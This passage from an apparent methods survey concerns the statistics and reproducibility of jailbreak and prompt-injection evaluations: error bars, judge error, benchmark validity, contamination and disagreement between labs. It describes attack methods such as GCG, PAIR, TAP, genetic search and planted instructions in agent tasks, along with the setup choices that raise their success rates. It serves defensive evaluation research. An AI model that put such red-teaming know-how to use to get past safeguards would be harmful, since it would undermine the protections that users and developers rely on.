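Hierarchical Bayesian models can also handle grouped data. They give each group its own success probability, assume that these probabilities come from a common distribution, and estimate the probabilities and the distribution together. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, this was the only method that had the right coverage for grouped questions at every sample size. However, the simulated data followed the model that the method assumed, and real jailbreak data may not.

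The margin of error depends on what the claim covers. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's February 2026 summary of its guidance on statistical models, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. In the example with 50 goals, the margin is only 1.6 points for the success rate on those exact goals, where only the randomness of the responses counts, but 4.8 points for goals of that kind in general. NIST found that two AI models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly in the wider population. The guidance also demonstrates mixed models, which estimate the variation between questions and within each question separately. They often give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions.

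### Comparing models and defences

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a prompt-injection benchmark from November, is an example of careful intervals. It has 90 cases in which an agent handles a task and encounters planted content meant to corrupt the result. In one case, a buyer in a dispute submits evidence that cites a false policy to inflate a refund. Each case has up to 19 versions of the attack, and the team ran every version on five models, which gave 7,165 attacked runs per defence.

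Without a defence, 17.0% of the 7,165 attack runs succeeded. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points either way. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues instead drew 90 cases at random with replacement, kept all the runs of each drawn case together, and recalculated the success rate. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the rates ran from 13.3% to 21.1%. An interval that wide implies that the 7,165 runs estimate the rate only about as precisely as 360 independent runs would.

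Spotlighting, which marks off untrusted text, lowered the success rate to 15.6%, with an interval of 12.0% to 19.4%. Its effect on such attacks is small but real, even though the two intervals overlap almost completely. Both rates come from the same cases, so a draw with many easy cases raises both. When the team calculated the difference within each draw, it was −1.4 points, with an interval of −2.3 to −0.6.

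Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a security policy, had a slightly larger average effect of −1.6 points, but its interval runs from −4.0 to +0.6. Its effect varied much more between cases. It cut the success rate from 14.8% to 6.4% on office tasks, but rates were slightly higher with it on software and marketplace tasks.

The same method works for two models tested on the same goals. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

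√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *c* × SE_A × SE_B),

where *c* is the correlation between the two models' scores across goals. Suppose model A has a success rate of 12% and model B 18%, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the tester ignores the pairing, the margin on the six-point difference is 6.9 points, and the difference could be chance. If *c* is 0.5, the margin falls to 4.9 points, which excludes zero.

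A tester who has only one attempt per goal can compare two models with McNemar's test, which *PACE* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents, specifies for its paired comparisons. The test uses only the goals on which the two models' results differ. Suppose that out of 100 goals, attackers achieve 8 on both models, 4 only on A and 10 only on B. The success rates are again 12% and 18%, but if the models were equally robust, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 10 would occur by chance 18% of the time.

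Detecting small differences between low success rates requires far larger tests. Kaur calculates that a tester who uses separate prompts for each model needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. With 400 prompts per model, the size of the HarmBench set, the chance is 19%.

### An uncertainty budget

Fiedler recommends stating which kinds of randomness an interval represents. Metrologists do this with an *uncertainty budget*, in which they list each source of error separately and then combine them.

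Take the test with 50 goals and 20 attempts at each, and suppose the judge marks 10% of the responses as harmful. In a sample labelled by people, the judge caught 90% of 100 real successes and wrongly flagged 2% of 200 failures. The correction for judge error gives a true rate *a* of (0.10 − 0.02)/0.88, or 9.1%. Its variance combines the sampling error with the uncertainty in the judge's two error rates:

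V(*a*) ≈ [V(ASR) + (1 − *a*)² × V(FPR) + *a*² × V(TPR)] / (TPR − FPR)².

Here V is the variance, which is the square of the standard error. The result is a standard error of 3.0 points and a 95% interval of 3.2% to 14.9%. Lee and colleagues also build a single interval from the test data and the human labels.

The formula is unreliable near zero for the same reason as the textbook interval. A tester can instead draw goals and labelled responses at random with replacement, recalculate the corrected rate, and repeat this thousands of times. If the human labels reveal no false positives by the judge, resampling will also understate the uncertainty, and a Bayesian estimate of the judge's error rates is safer.

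| Source of error | Standard error, in points | Can data estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled goals | 2.6 | Yes, from the differences between goals |
| Random responses | 0.9 | Yes, from repeated attempts at each goal |
| Attack runs | 1.5 (assumed) | Yes, if the tester repeats the whole attack |
| Judge error | 1.1 | Yes, from human labels, if the labels are right |
| Model version | Unknown | Only for versions the tester can run |
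| Choice of attacks | Unknown | Only for the attacks the tester tries |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the four known lines give a total of 3.3 points and an interval of 2.5% to 15.6%. The sampled goals account for more than 60% of the variance, so adding goals would narrow the interval much more than adding human labels or attempts at the same goals.

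Variation between attack runs is easy to overlook. If the attacker is a language model trained for the purpose, one lucky training run raises the success rate on every goal. Resampling the goals can't reveal this, because all the results come from the same trained attacker. The tester has to retrain the attacker from a different random seed and see how much the success rate changes.

Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the largest error came from the language models used as judges. Three models classified 141 responses as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. The judges' disagreement about particular responses made up 43.9% of the total variance, compared with about 4% for the wording. An interval that ignored these choices contained the reference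 value only 80% of the time. Adding responses makes this problem worse, because the interval narrows while the error from relying on one judge stays the same. Messing measured disagreement between judges, which does not reveal the mistakes they share.

*When Scanners Lie* (2026) uses a cruder method, extending the error bar above and below each success rate by the judge's error rate on that type of attack. If the judge misclassifies 10% of responses, the true success rate in the test can't be more than ten points from the reported one. This worst-case range covers judge error but not sampling error. It is usually wider than necessary because it ignores that false positives and missed successes can offset each other.

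An error bar cannot cover changes that a developer makes to a hosted model after the test, because no amount of data on the old version shows how the new one will behave. If the tester names the exact version and date, the version becomes part of the estimand, and the interval doesn't need to allow for such changes. The result then applies only to that version, which people may have stopped using.

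### Attacks that nobody tried

Naming the attacks likewise makes them part of the estimand, as Chouldechova and colleagues define it, so the interval covers only those attacks. With 10,000 independent attempts from the standard list, the interval around the 1% attack success rate against Spotlighting would have been about 0.8% to 1.2%, far below the 95% that the adaptive search reached.

The lower limit, but not the upper, still holds for a stronger attacker with the same access and budget, because that attacker can always use the tested attack.

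A tester could try to estimate the missing line by treating the attacks as a sample. If the tester tries 12 attacks and the next one comes from the same population, each of the 13 is equally likely to be the strongest, so the new one has a 1/13 chance, or about 8%, of beating all the others. If 20 new attacks appear in the following year, the chance that at least one of them beats the original 12 is 20/32, or 63%. This calculation doesn't estimate how much stronger a new attack would be. It is also probably too optimistic, because it assumes that old and new attacks are alike, whereas researchers design new attacks to beat current defences.

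Expert judgement could fill part of the gap. Metrology offers a precedent, since its standard vocabulary allows a line in the uncertainty budget to rest on information other than repeated measurements, including personal experience. An experienced red-teamer could use past results to estimate the probability that a skilled team would break the model within a month. Nasr and colleagues, for example, broke all twelve of the defences they studied. Someone who began with no view about the share of defences that such a team can break would now put the chance of it breaking the next one at 13/14, or 93%. That figure could be too high for other defences, because the researchers may have chosen ones they expected to break.

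Kaur shows how a failed attack should change such a judgement. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being weak, and an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of weak models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the probability that the model is weak falls to 10%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the probability only to 40%. A tester therefore needs to know how the same campaign performs against a reference model with a known weakness, which Kaur notes developers almost never report. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to establish, because someone first has to decide which models are acceptable.

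Putting such a judgement into an interval is open to serious objections. Bowyer and colleagues warn that an informative prior, a starting belief that favours some values over others, gives well-calibrated intervals only if the information behind it is right, and that the choice of prior can be arbitrary. With an ordinary success rate, the choice matters less as data accumulate, because two people with different priors will have similar estimates after a thousand attempts. But data from a weak attack may never make them agree on how strong an untried attack is. A developer who wants a low figure could also choose an optimistic expert.

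These objections are good reasons to keep the judgement out of the interval, but omitting it from the report would encourage readers to treat the unknown line as zero. A tester can give the measured interval first and the expert's probability separately, with the reasons for it and a deadline. Others can then check over the years whether attacks the expert called 10% likely succeed about 10% of the time.

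## Can a fixed test set serve as a reference standard?

Two testers who choose their own goals, attacks and judges can get different success rates for the same model, and neither can tell whose rate is more accurate. Other fields deal with this problem by giving every laboratory the same well-studied sample.

### What a reference material does

A hospital laboratory can buy human serum with a certified cholesterol content. If the certificate gives 5.0 units, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the laboratory's analyser reads 5.6, the analyser is probably reading too high. The staff can find this out without consulting another laboratory.

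Metrologists call such serum a *certified reference material*. NIST's glossary *SRM Definitions*, updated in November 2026, requires any reference material to be homogeneous and stable enough for its intended use. A certified material also has at least one certified value, and its certificate states the uncertainty. NIST certifies a value only after investigating or accounting for every known or suspected source of bias.

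Under JCGM's definition of *reference material*, laboratories can use serum without an assigned value to check precision but not to calibrate an instrument. A laboratory can measure the same batch every week and notice if the readings drift, but it can't tell whether they are right.

A set of prompts easily meets the requirements of homogeneity and stability, because every tester receives the same characters and text doesn't decay in storage. But the set lacks an assigned value. Serum contains the same amount of cholesterol whichever analyser measures it, whereas a prompt's success rate depends on the model that receives it. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval in which techniques that worked against one AI system were often less effective against others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* dataset records, item by item, whether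 jailbreaks succeeded against six models. This record shows which items are hard for those six, but a seventh model may have different weaknesses.

The comparison with the cholesterol test also has a mismatch. In that test, the serum is the sample and the analyser is the instrument, whereas in a robustness test, the model is the sample and the prompts, attacks and judge make up the instrument. The counterpart of certified serum is therefore a model with a known weakness, which is what Kaur wants testers to use. If a tester attacks such a model and finds nothing, the test is at fault. An open-weight model would suit because its parameters stay fixed, and a developer could plant a weakness during training so that nobody doubts it exists. The planted weakness would set a minimum that a competent tester should find, though it would not give the model a certified attack success rate that holds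 for every attacker.

Ghosh and colleagues took a small step in this direction. They included OLMo v1.0, an older open model with less safety training, as a control to show how difficult their benchmark is. However, OLMo has no assigned failure rate against which to check the result. (Their benchmark also has a "reference system", built from the two best-scoring small open models, but its purpose is to anchor the grades, not to test the evaluator.)

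### The main test sets

Some test sets contain only goals, such as requests for malware, and leave the choice of attack to the tester. Others contain finished attacks. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) classify the harm a response could do separately from the method used to elicit it. The distinction affects how long a test set stays useful. A request for malware will still be harmful in ten years, but a developer can train a model to refuse a particular jailbreak soon after it appears.

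The best-known goal sets are old for this field. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023 with 520 harmful requests. HarmBench followed in 2024 with 400 requests, sorted by type of harm. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) describes JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, both also from 2024, as derivatives of these two sets. It reports that more than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench and their main derivatives.

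Researchers, including Feng and colleagues and Schwinn and colleagues, still use HarmBench widely. Developers used it less consistently, at least at first. In 2024, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) examined more than 20 prominent models and found full HarmBench results, from either the developer or the benchmark's creators, for only three.

MLCommons has built larger sets. For its AILuminate benchmark, three contractors wrote 24,000 English prompts in 12 categories of harm. Half of the prompts imitate a naive user who asks for harmful material outright, and half imitate someone who knows a few simple tricks. For version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons turned 1,200 of the public AILuminate prompts into attacks, using techniques such as role-play and translation.

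The next version, in February 2026, contained no comparative results. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues explained that nobody had yet measured how reliable the judges were on each type of attack, so a ranking could mislead. They also warned that a model may appear to become more robust only because the set of attacks has changed. MLCommons published results again with version 1.0.

Each item in a prompt injection test has to include a task for the agent, material for it to work on, the planted instructions and a way to check what the agent did. The benchmark by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues has 90 of these. A fixed set of such items standardises the agent's surroundings as well as the attack.

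A benchmark is *saturated* when most models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. The table combines results from Golchin and Wetter, who sent plain requests to ten models, with figures from MLCommons and from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own tests. The rates come from different tests, so they are not comparable between rows.

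| Test set | Contents | Access | How much room is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful requests | Public | Plain requests succeed 3.9% of the time on average |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests, with a judge | Public | Plain requests succeed 3.5% of the time on average |
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests | Public | Plain requests succeed 10.6% of the time on average |
| AILuminate v1.0 | 24,000 prompts | 1,200 public | No system had the top grade in the first results |
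| Gray Swan's chemical misuse test | Jailbreaks over one or more turns | Private | 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon |

AdvBench and StrongREJECT are close to saturated when testers send the requests unmodified. A 3.9% success rate on AdvBench is about 20 successes per model, which leaves little room to distinguish the better models. Neither set is saturated when testers use the requests as goals for stronger attacks. AILuminate reserves its top grade for systems with fewer than 0.1% harmful responses, and MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* page reports that no system had reached that grade, with or without jailbreaks.

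### Requests that break no policy

A test has *content validity* if its items represent what it is supposed to measure. The set of 160 requests that Chu and colleagues used to compare 17 jailbreak methods shows how a test can fall short of this. It has ten requests for each of 16 kinds of use that companies such as OpenAI and Google prohibit. Even without a jailbreak, the models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content.

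Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found a simpler explanation than that the models were unsafe. Many of the requests would not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading. The requests about adult content included one for tips on dating apps and one asking how adult websites charge their subscribers.

They then checked all ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy, which prohibits, for example, campaign material aimed at specific groups. Complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, seven cases were borderline, and two were harmless. A recurring fault was that the request only asked whether the model *could* do something prohibited. A model that only answers "yes" may be wrong about its abilities, but it has not produced any campaign material.

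Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and contrasted them with OpenAI's explicit ban on such uses. But only one of the category's ten requests clearly violates the ban, so those rates are very weak evidence of whether it works. A better judge would not help, because the problem is in the requests rather than the scoring. Comparisons between categories have a related problem, since nobody has matched their difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

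AdvBench and HarmBench have almost the opposite fault. Golchin and Wetter found that the requests in both are full of alarming phrases, such as "without getting caught", that a real attacker would avoid. Blunt wording is an advantage in a list of goals, because it leaves no doubt about what the attacker wants and the attack itself can disguise the request. But it is a fault when someone sends the requests unchanged and reports the result as robustness.

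Duplicates are a problem in either case. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of requests, and more than 45% of those in AdvBench were nearly identical to at least one other. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at that threshold. The scores may partly reflect shared sentence patterns, but a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next, so AdvBench's 520 requests provide less information than 520 independent ones would. Kaur's upper limit of 0.57% for a model that refuses all of them assumes 520 independent trials. If they were equivalent to only 100, the limit would be about 3%.

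The mix of goals in a test set also matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), proposes multiplying each category's failure rate by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 4.9% of requests for hateful content and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, about three times the rate. Requests for sexual content were also about 40 times as common, so the expected number of failures per conversation was about 130 times as high. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual content than its own formula gives.) These weights reflect what ordinary users ask for, and nobody has comparable data on determined attackers.

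### Keeping only what judges can judge

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues tried to improve a test set by removing the requests on which judges make the most mistakes. They ranked their 100 HarmBench requests by how often four judges agreed with the human labels on the responses, and kept the top 41 as ReliableBench. The judges' average accuracy rose to 70%, from either 57% (in the text) or 53% (in a figure caption).

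Even at 70% accuracy, three verdicts in ten are wrong, although these were difficult responses that another judge had already flagged. The true improvement is also likely to be smaller. Schwinn and colleagues used the same labels to choose the 41 requests and to measure accuracy on them, so some requests will have been chosen by luck. JCGM rules out this kind of reuse in metrology, where a laboratory cannot use one reference material both to calibrate a measurement and to check its quality. New responses to the same 41 requests would give a fairer figure.

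A more serious concern is that easily judged harms may differ from the rest. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that explicit violence is easier to recognise than subtle propaganda, and they found that judging accuracy varied with the type of harm. A developer who tests only on the easily judged types could miss a weakness on the others. Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of easily judged goals and 40% of the others, and the full set has 41 goals of the first kind and 59 of the second. The true rate is 27.7%, but even a perfect judge would report 10% on the shorter list. Shortening the list reduces judging error but may introduce a larger error, which better judging can't reveal because the missing goals are no longer in the test.

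ReliableBench is therefore most useful for comparing attacks on the kinds of harm it covers. Testers who want to make claims about a model's general robustness should keep the difficult goals and pay people to judge the responses.

The same paper includes another set, JudgeStressTest, that is closer to a true reference material. It consists of 971 human-labeled responses, chosen because at most one of the four judges classified each correctly. Here the judge is the instrument, the response is the sample and the human label is the assigned value. A developer can run a new judge on the set and see where it fails. The result doesn't estimate the judge's accuracy in normal use, because every item was chosen to be difficult. The human labels also contain errors.

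### Public sets and private sets

Anyone can inspect a public test set, including developers who want a good score. The items can enter a model's training data by accident with other text from the internet (*contamination*), or a developer can deliberately train the model to refuse them. Either way, the attack success rate falls without the model becoming much harder to attack.

There is little direct evidence that models have been trained on the test items. Yu and colleagues list contamination as a risk but don't measure it, and Chouldechova and colleagues give only a hypothetical example. Golchin and Wetter report the most suggestive result. When they had a language model remove the alarming phrases from the prompts while keeping the intent, average attack success rates on AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT rose to between 79% and 88%. Models have evidently learned to refuse the test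 sets' style of wording. But they could have learned this from other material with similar wording, so the result doesn't prove that anyone trained on the test items.

A cleaner test would compare public items with hidden ones from the same source, which AILuminate's design allows. Ghosh and colleagues drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from one pool: a practice set for developers and an official set for grading. They published a tenth of the practice set and share the rest on request, but they keep the official set confidential. They also hold prompts in reserve, which they can rotate into the official set to look for signs that developers have trained to the test.

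Suppose a system gives harmful responses to 1.0% of the practice prompts and 1.4% of the official ones. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The developer has probably tuned the system to the practice set. With only the 1,200 published prompts to compare, the standard error would be 0.31 points, and the same gap could plausibly be chance. Only MLCommons can run this check, because nobody else has the official prompts.

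Outsiders can't check a private test set for faults. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the harmless "political" requests because Chu and colleagues had published them, and Golchin and Wetter could count AdvBench's duplicates because that set is public too. If the official AILuminate prompts have similar faults, outsiders can't find them. MLCommons did check its prompts, but in the realism check fifteen volunteers read 30 to 50 prompts each, or at most 750 across four languages. The English sets alone contain 24,000. MLCommons also keeps its judging models secret so that no developer can use them as a filter to get a perfect score. For its jailbreak benchmark v0.5, it also withheld the attacks and the names of the tested systems, which left little that outsiders could verify.

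Secrecy is also hard to maintain. A tester who sends private prompts to a hosted model reveals them to the company that runs it, which could keep them. MLCommons relies partly on rules to address this. Developers who tune a system to the test without making it safer risk exclusion, and those who break its conditions can face a permanent ban. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues suggest a compromise that gives qualified auditors and participants controlled access to the test materials.

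The other remedy is to keep replacing the items. Gray Swan keeps its benchmarks private and collects new attacks through public competitions, 19 of them since September 2024. The latest ended on November 27, 2026. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a more automated approach, which turns the output of jailbreak programs into a fixed benchmark that researchers can later renew. It presents this as a way around saturation and contamination, but not as a replacement for red teaming.

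Each replacement makes it harder to compare results over time. NIST gives each reissued material a new suffix and its own certificate. MLCommons likewise requires developers to name the benchmark version and to label results from withdrawn versions "obsolete". Two editions can still differ in difficulty, so a tester could link them by running both on several open-weight models whose parameters have not changed. If the success rate is four points higher on the new edition for every model, the new items are harder to resist, and the tester can adjust for the difference. If it is ten points higher for one model and lower for another, no single adjustment will work. PRISM Eval found that techniques vary in strength from system to system, which suggests that such uneven changes will be common with attack sets.

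### Where a fixed set is useful

A fixed set works well as a *regression test*, which checks whether a new version of a system fails where the old one succeeded. Both versions face the same items, so the tester can use a paired comparison. Cisco (2026), a vendor report, suggests holding back a deployment if results get worse on the most important types of attack and content. An increase in failures is good evidence of a problem, as long as the settings and the judge are unchanged. A decrease is harder to interpret, because the developer may have trained on the items.

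Fixed sets can also support minimum requirements. Kaiyom and colleagues included SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 obviously harmful requests, as a rough "lower-bound" test. A model that helps with such requests when they are put plainly is unsafe by almost any standard, and a buyer or regulator could reasonably reject it. Passing proves much less, since an attacker can ask in another way.

A third use resembles the weekly check with uncertified serum. A tester can run the same prompts on the same open-weight model every month. Because both are fixed, if the success rate changes by more than chance allows, the tester's own software, settings or judge has changed. This check needs no assigned value, and it can catch faults that would otherwise look like progress in the models.

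No fixed test set can estimate how well a model will withstand an attacker who adapts. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed test only known risks with predetermined inputs, and that only about a third specify which risks they leave out. Ghosh and colleagues expect an expert using adaptive techniques to get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses than their benchmark does. In PRISM Eval's preliminary study, an automated attacker raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of revision, so a test set made from the original prompts would have shown only the 8%.

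## Do different evaluators get the same result?

Two evaluators who use the same test set can still get different success rates, because they may run the attacks, configure the model or judge the responses differently. A team that repeats its own test changes almost nothing, so the variation in its results is the smallest disagreement that separate evaluators can expect.

### Repeating the same test

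The same attack on the same model doesn't always succeed on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran a *genetic search* three times against Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, with 100 harmful requests, changing only the random seed. This attack recombines sentences placed around the request and keeps the versions that come closest to working. It succeeded 74% of the time overall, and the verdicts on individual requests had an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. If two runs each succeed on 74 of the 100 requests, that correlation means about 15 requests get different verdicts. A developer who used only one run's list of successes to decide what to fix would miss several requests that succeeded in the other.

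Most of this variation came from the attack's random choices, but the judge and the model added some. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their judge identical prompts at temperature zero, and its verdicts differed in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs. They also sent 700 attack prompts to the tested systems a second time, and 6.3% of the responses changed. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, but when two words are almost tied, rounding differences can decide between them. These differences depend on which other prompts the computer is processing at the same time.

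Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) report a similar problem with hosted models in *The Great Pretender*. They sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature zero. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The paper's rule that every repeat must succeed can be written as a formula. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts succeed with probability *p*^*k*. The rate for the whole test is the average over goals:

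ASR(*k*) = E[*p*^*k*].

This metric counts a goal only if every attempt succeeds, whereas ASR@N counts it if any attempt does. In the earlier example, with a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, 9% of single attempts succeed. With ten attempts per goal, at least one succeeds on 41% of goals, but all ten succeed on only about 0.02%. With two attempts per goal (*k* = 2), both succeed on 2.4%. So if a second evaluator makes one new attempt at each goal that the first evaluator achieved, only about 26% of those attempts will succeed (2.4 / 9.1).

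Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open-weight models. When they required ten harmful verdicts instead of one, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For the automated attack PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature zero, and Monteuuis and colleagues attribute it entirely to the judge's randomness. The experiment therefore shows that the judge gave inconsistent verdicts on borderline responses. The paper presents the drop as evidence that jailbreaks often work once and then fail, but the experiment does not show how often a model that has complied once will refuse the next time.

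The numbers are also rough. The error bars in the appendix are based on 1,000 prompts, but the results section mentions a set of ten, and JailbreakBench, the source of the prompts, has only 100 harmful requests. If ten is correct, five runs give 50 results, and the 95% interval around PAIR's 80% would be about 67% to 89% even if those results were independent. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a higher judge temperature raises or lowers the success rate.

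### Rebuilding a published attack

A team reproducing an attack has to work from whatever the original team published. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks, 22 with official code and 8 from the paper's text alone. One agent planned the work, another wrote the program, and a third checked it against the plan. The team then ran each attack on the original paper's model and test set, with the same judge where possible.

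The rebuilt attacks typically scored 5.7 percentage points above or below the published rates. Of the 30 attacks, 18 came within five points and six missed by more than ten, with extremes of 16 points below and 20 above. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored only 0.26 points above the published rates, because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The gaps have a standard deviation of about eight points, so even a careful rerun of such an attack can easily land 10 or 15 points from the published figure.

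Fang and colleagues also used the published rates to decide which attacks needed more work. If a rebuilt attack scored more than ten points below its published rate, a more capable agent looked for mistakes and tried to fix them. This happened for six attacks and raised the average gap by about two points. Attacks that scored far above the published rate were not checked this way. Using the published rates like this is sensible for building a working collection of attacks, but it makes the reruns less independent as measurements.

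Half of the papers had reported success rates above 90%. Their attacks scored 3.2 points lower on average in the reruns, while those from the other half scored 3.7 points higher. We would expect this pattern if luck had contributed to the most extreme results, but it is only weak evidence of luck because a rate near 100% has little room to rise.

Rebuilt attacks scored higher when the team had the original code. The eight rebuilt from text alone averaged 4.5 points below the published results, and the 22 rebuilt with code averaged two points above them. The team rebuilt five attacks both ways, and their average success rate was 66.5% from text alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. One multi-turn attack scored 48.6 points lower without its code. The details missing from the text were mostly small, such as default settings, retry rules and the exact prompt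 format.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with one set of requests and one judge. The published success rates poorly predicted performance on other models. TAP, an automated attack that tries several rewordings at once, had a published rate of 94% on GPT-4o but scored 0% on GPT-5.1. Another attack's success rate ranged from 0% on GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on Qwen3-14B.

Tests under the common protocol also showed that the most effective type of attack depends on the model. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the model's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for attacks that generate many candidates at random. On GPT-5.1, the random attacks succeeded more often, at 50.9% compared with 26.8%. Two evaluators who run the same attacks correctly could therefore disagree about which is strongest because they chose different models.

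### Small changes to the set-up

Settings that papers seldom mention can affect results as much as the choice of attack. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG, the character-string attack, on Llama 3.1 8B in six configurations a researcher might reasonably choose. Each row below the baseline changes one setting.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
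|---|---|
| Baseline: Meta's chat template, strict filter, 16-bit numbers | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Filter from a popular version of the attack | 78% |
| Filter that also allows characters outside basic English text | 73% |
| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The chat template is the hidden formatting that marks who is speaking, and the system message contains standing instructions for the model. The filter controls which characters the attack may use, and a loose one can allow inputs that no real user could type. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, but the 30-point drop without a system message is much too large to dismiss as chance. In another test, on Llama 2, mishandling a single invisible space lowered the attack's success rate by 28%. A tester who made that mistake would get no error message,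 and the model would appear more robust than it is.

Judging and the number of attempts make an even larger difference. Nguyen and colleagues, who found the 96.0% and 2.7% rates for the same translation attacks, also used a trained classifier as a third judge, which gave a rate of 62.7%. Averaged over eight attacks and three models, the success rate was 68.3% with the keyword rule, 26.8% with the stricter language model and 20.0% with the classifier. The classifier was stricter than the language model for an attack based on fictional scenarios, where it counted no successes and the language model counted 37.3%, but it was much more lenient for translation.

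Vicuna was the most vulnerable of the three models under all three judges. Rankings of models may therefore stay the same across judges even when rankings of attacks change, although three models are too few to establish this. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, so the variation in their rates between runs is unknown.

Beyer and colleagues consider the objection that this may not matter much in practice, because machine learning has often progressed despite flawed measures and a small, noisy test can still detect a large effect. The objection is a good defence of quick experiments, but it is less convincing when a buyer or regulator compares rates from different laboratories, because an undocumented setting can produce a large difference by itself.

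### Separate organisations testing the same model

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. Its main jailbreak test used 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 variations. OpenAI's two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, scored slightly better than the Claude models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap between the Claude models and o3 and o4-mini came from errors by the automated judge. The judge made more errors on the Claude models because it often did not count a polite redirection as a refusal.

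Anthropic's results only partly match this ranking. According to VentureBeat, o3 looked better aligned than Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests, but o4-mini looked worse than either Claude model. Anthropic used long simulated scenarios to see how models behave in high-stakes situations, and these covered much more than jailbreaks. Because the two companies measured different things on an overlapping set of models, we can learn little from their disagreement about o4-mini about whether either test is reproducible.

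Evaluators disagree more sharply about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, in *Security Stress Test*. Ubicloud, a cloud company, also published scores for it, on a scale where higher appears to mean safer.

| Evaluator | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | Direct requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism | 100% refused |
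| Ubicloud | Harmful requests from StrongREJECT and HarmBench | Score of 84.42 |
| Struppek and colleagues | Three attacks that took 15 to 150 minutes to prepare | 98% to 100% succeeded |
| Ubicloud | Two automated attacks, PAIR and GCG, from JailbreakBench | Score of 93.5 |

The model looks safer in FAR.AI's test than in Ubicloud's when the requests are direct, but far less safe when someone attacks it. If Ubicloud's score is the share of attacks that fail, its attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, while FAR.AI's almost always succeeded. Both results could be correct. FAR.AI's requests were about extreme harms, which a model may refuse more reliably than the mix of requests in the public sets. FAR.AI's attackers also chose methods that worked on this model, whereas Ubicloud ran standard attacks.

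DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest jailbreak score of the four models in Ubicloud's table, at 93.5, while the other three scored between 99.5 and 100. Its last place suggests a weakness, but a reader who saw only its score might conclude that the model was well protected.

Public trackers don't yet provide a better check. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four models under identical conditions in July. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each cheap to break. In Gray Swan's later chemical misuse test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also did better than Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but these are newer models, so the two tests don't show whether the evaluators would agree about the same model.

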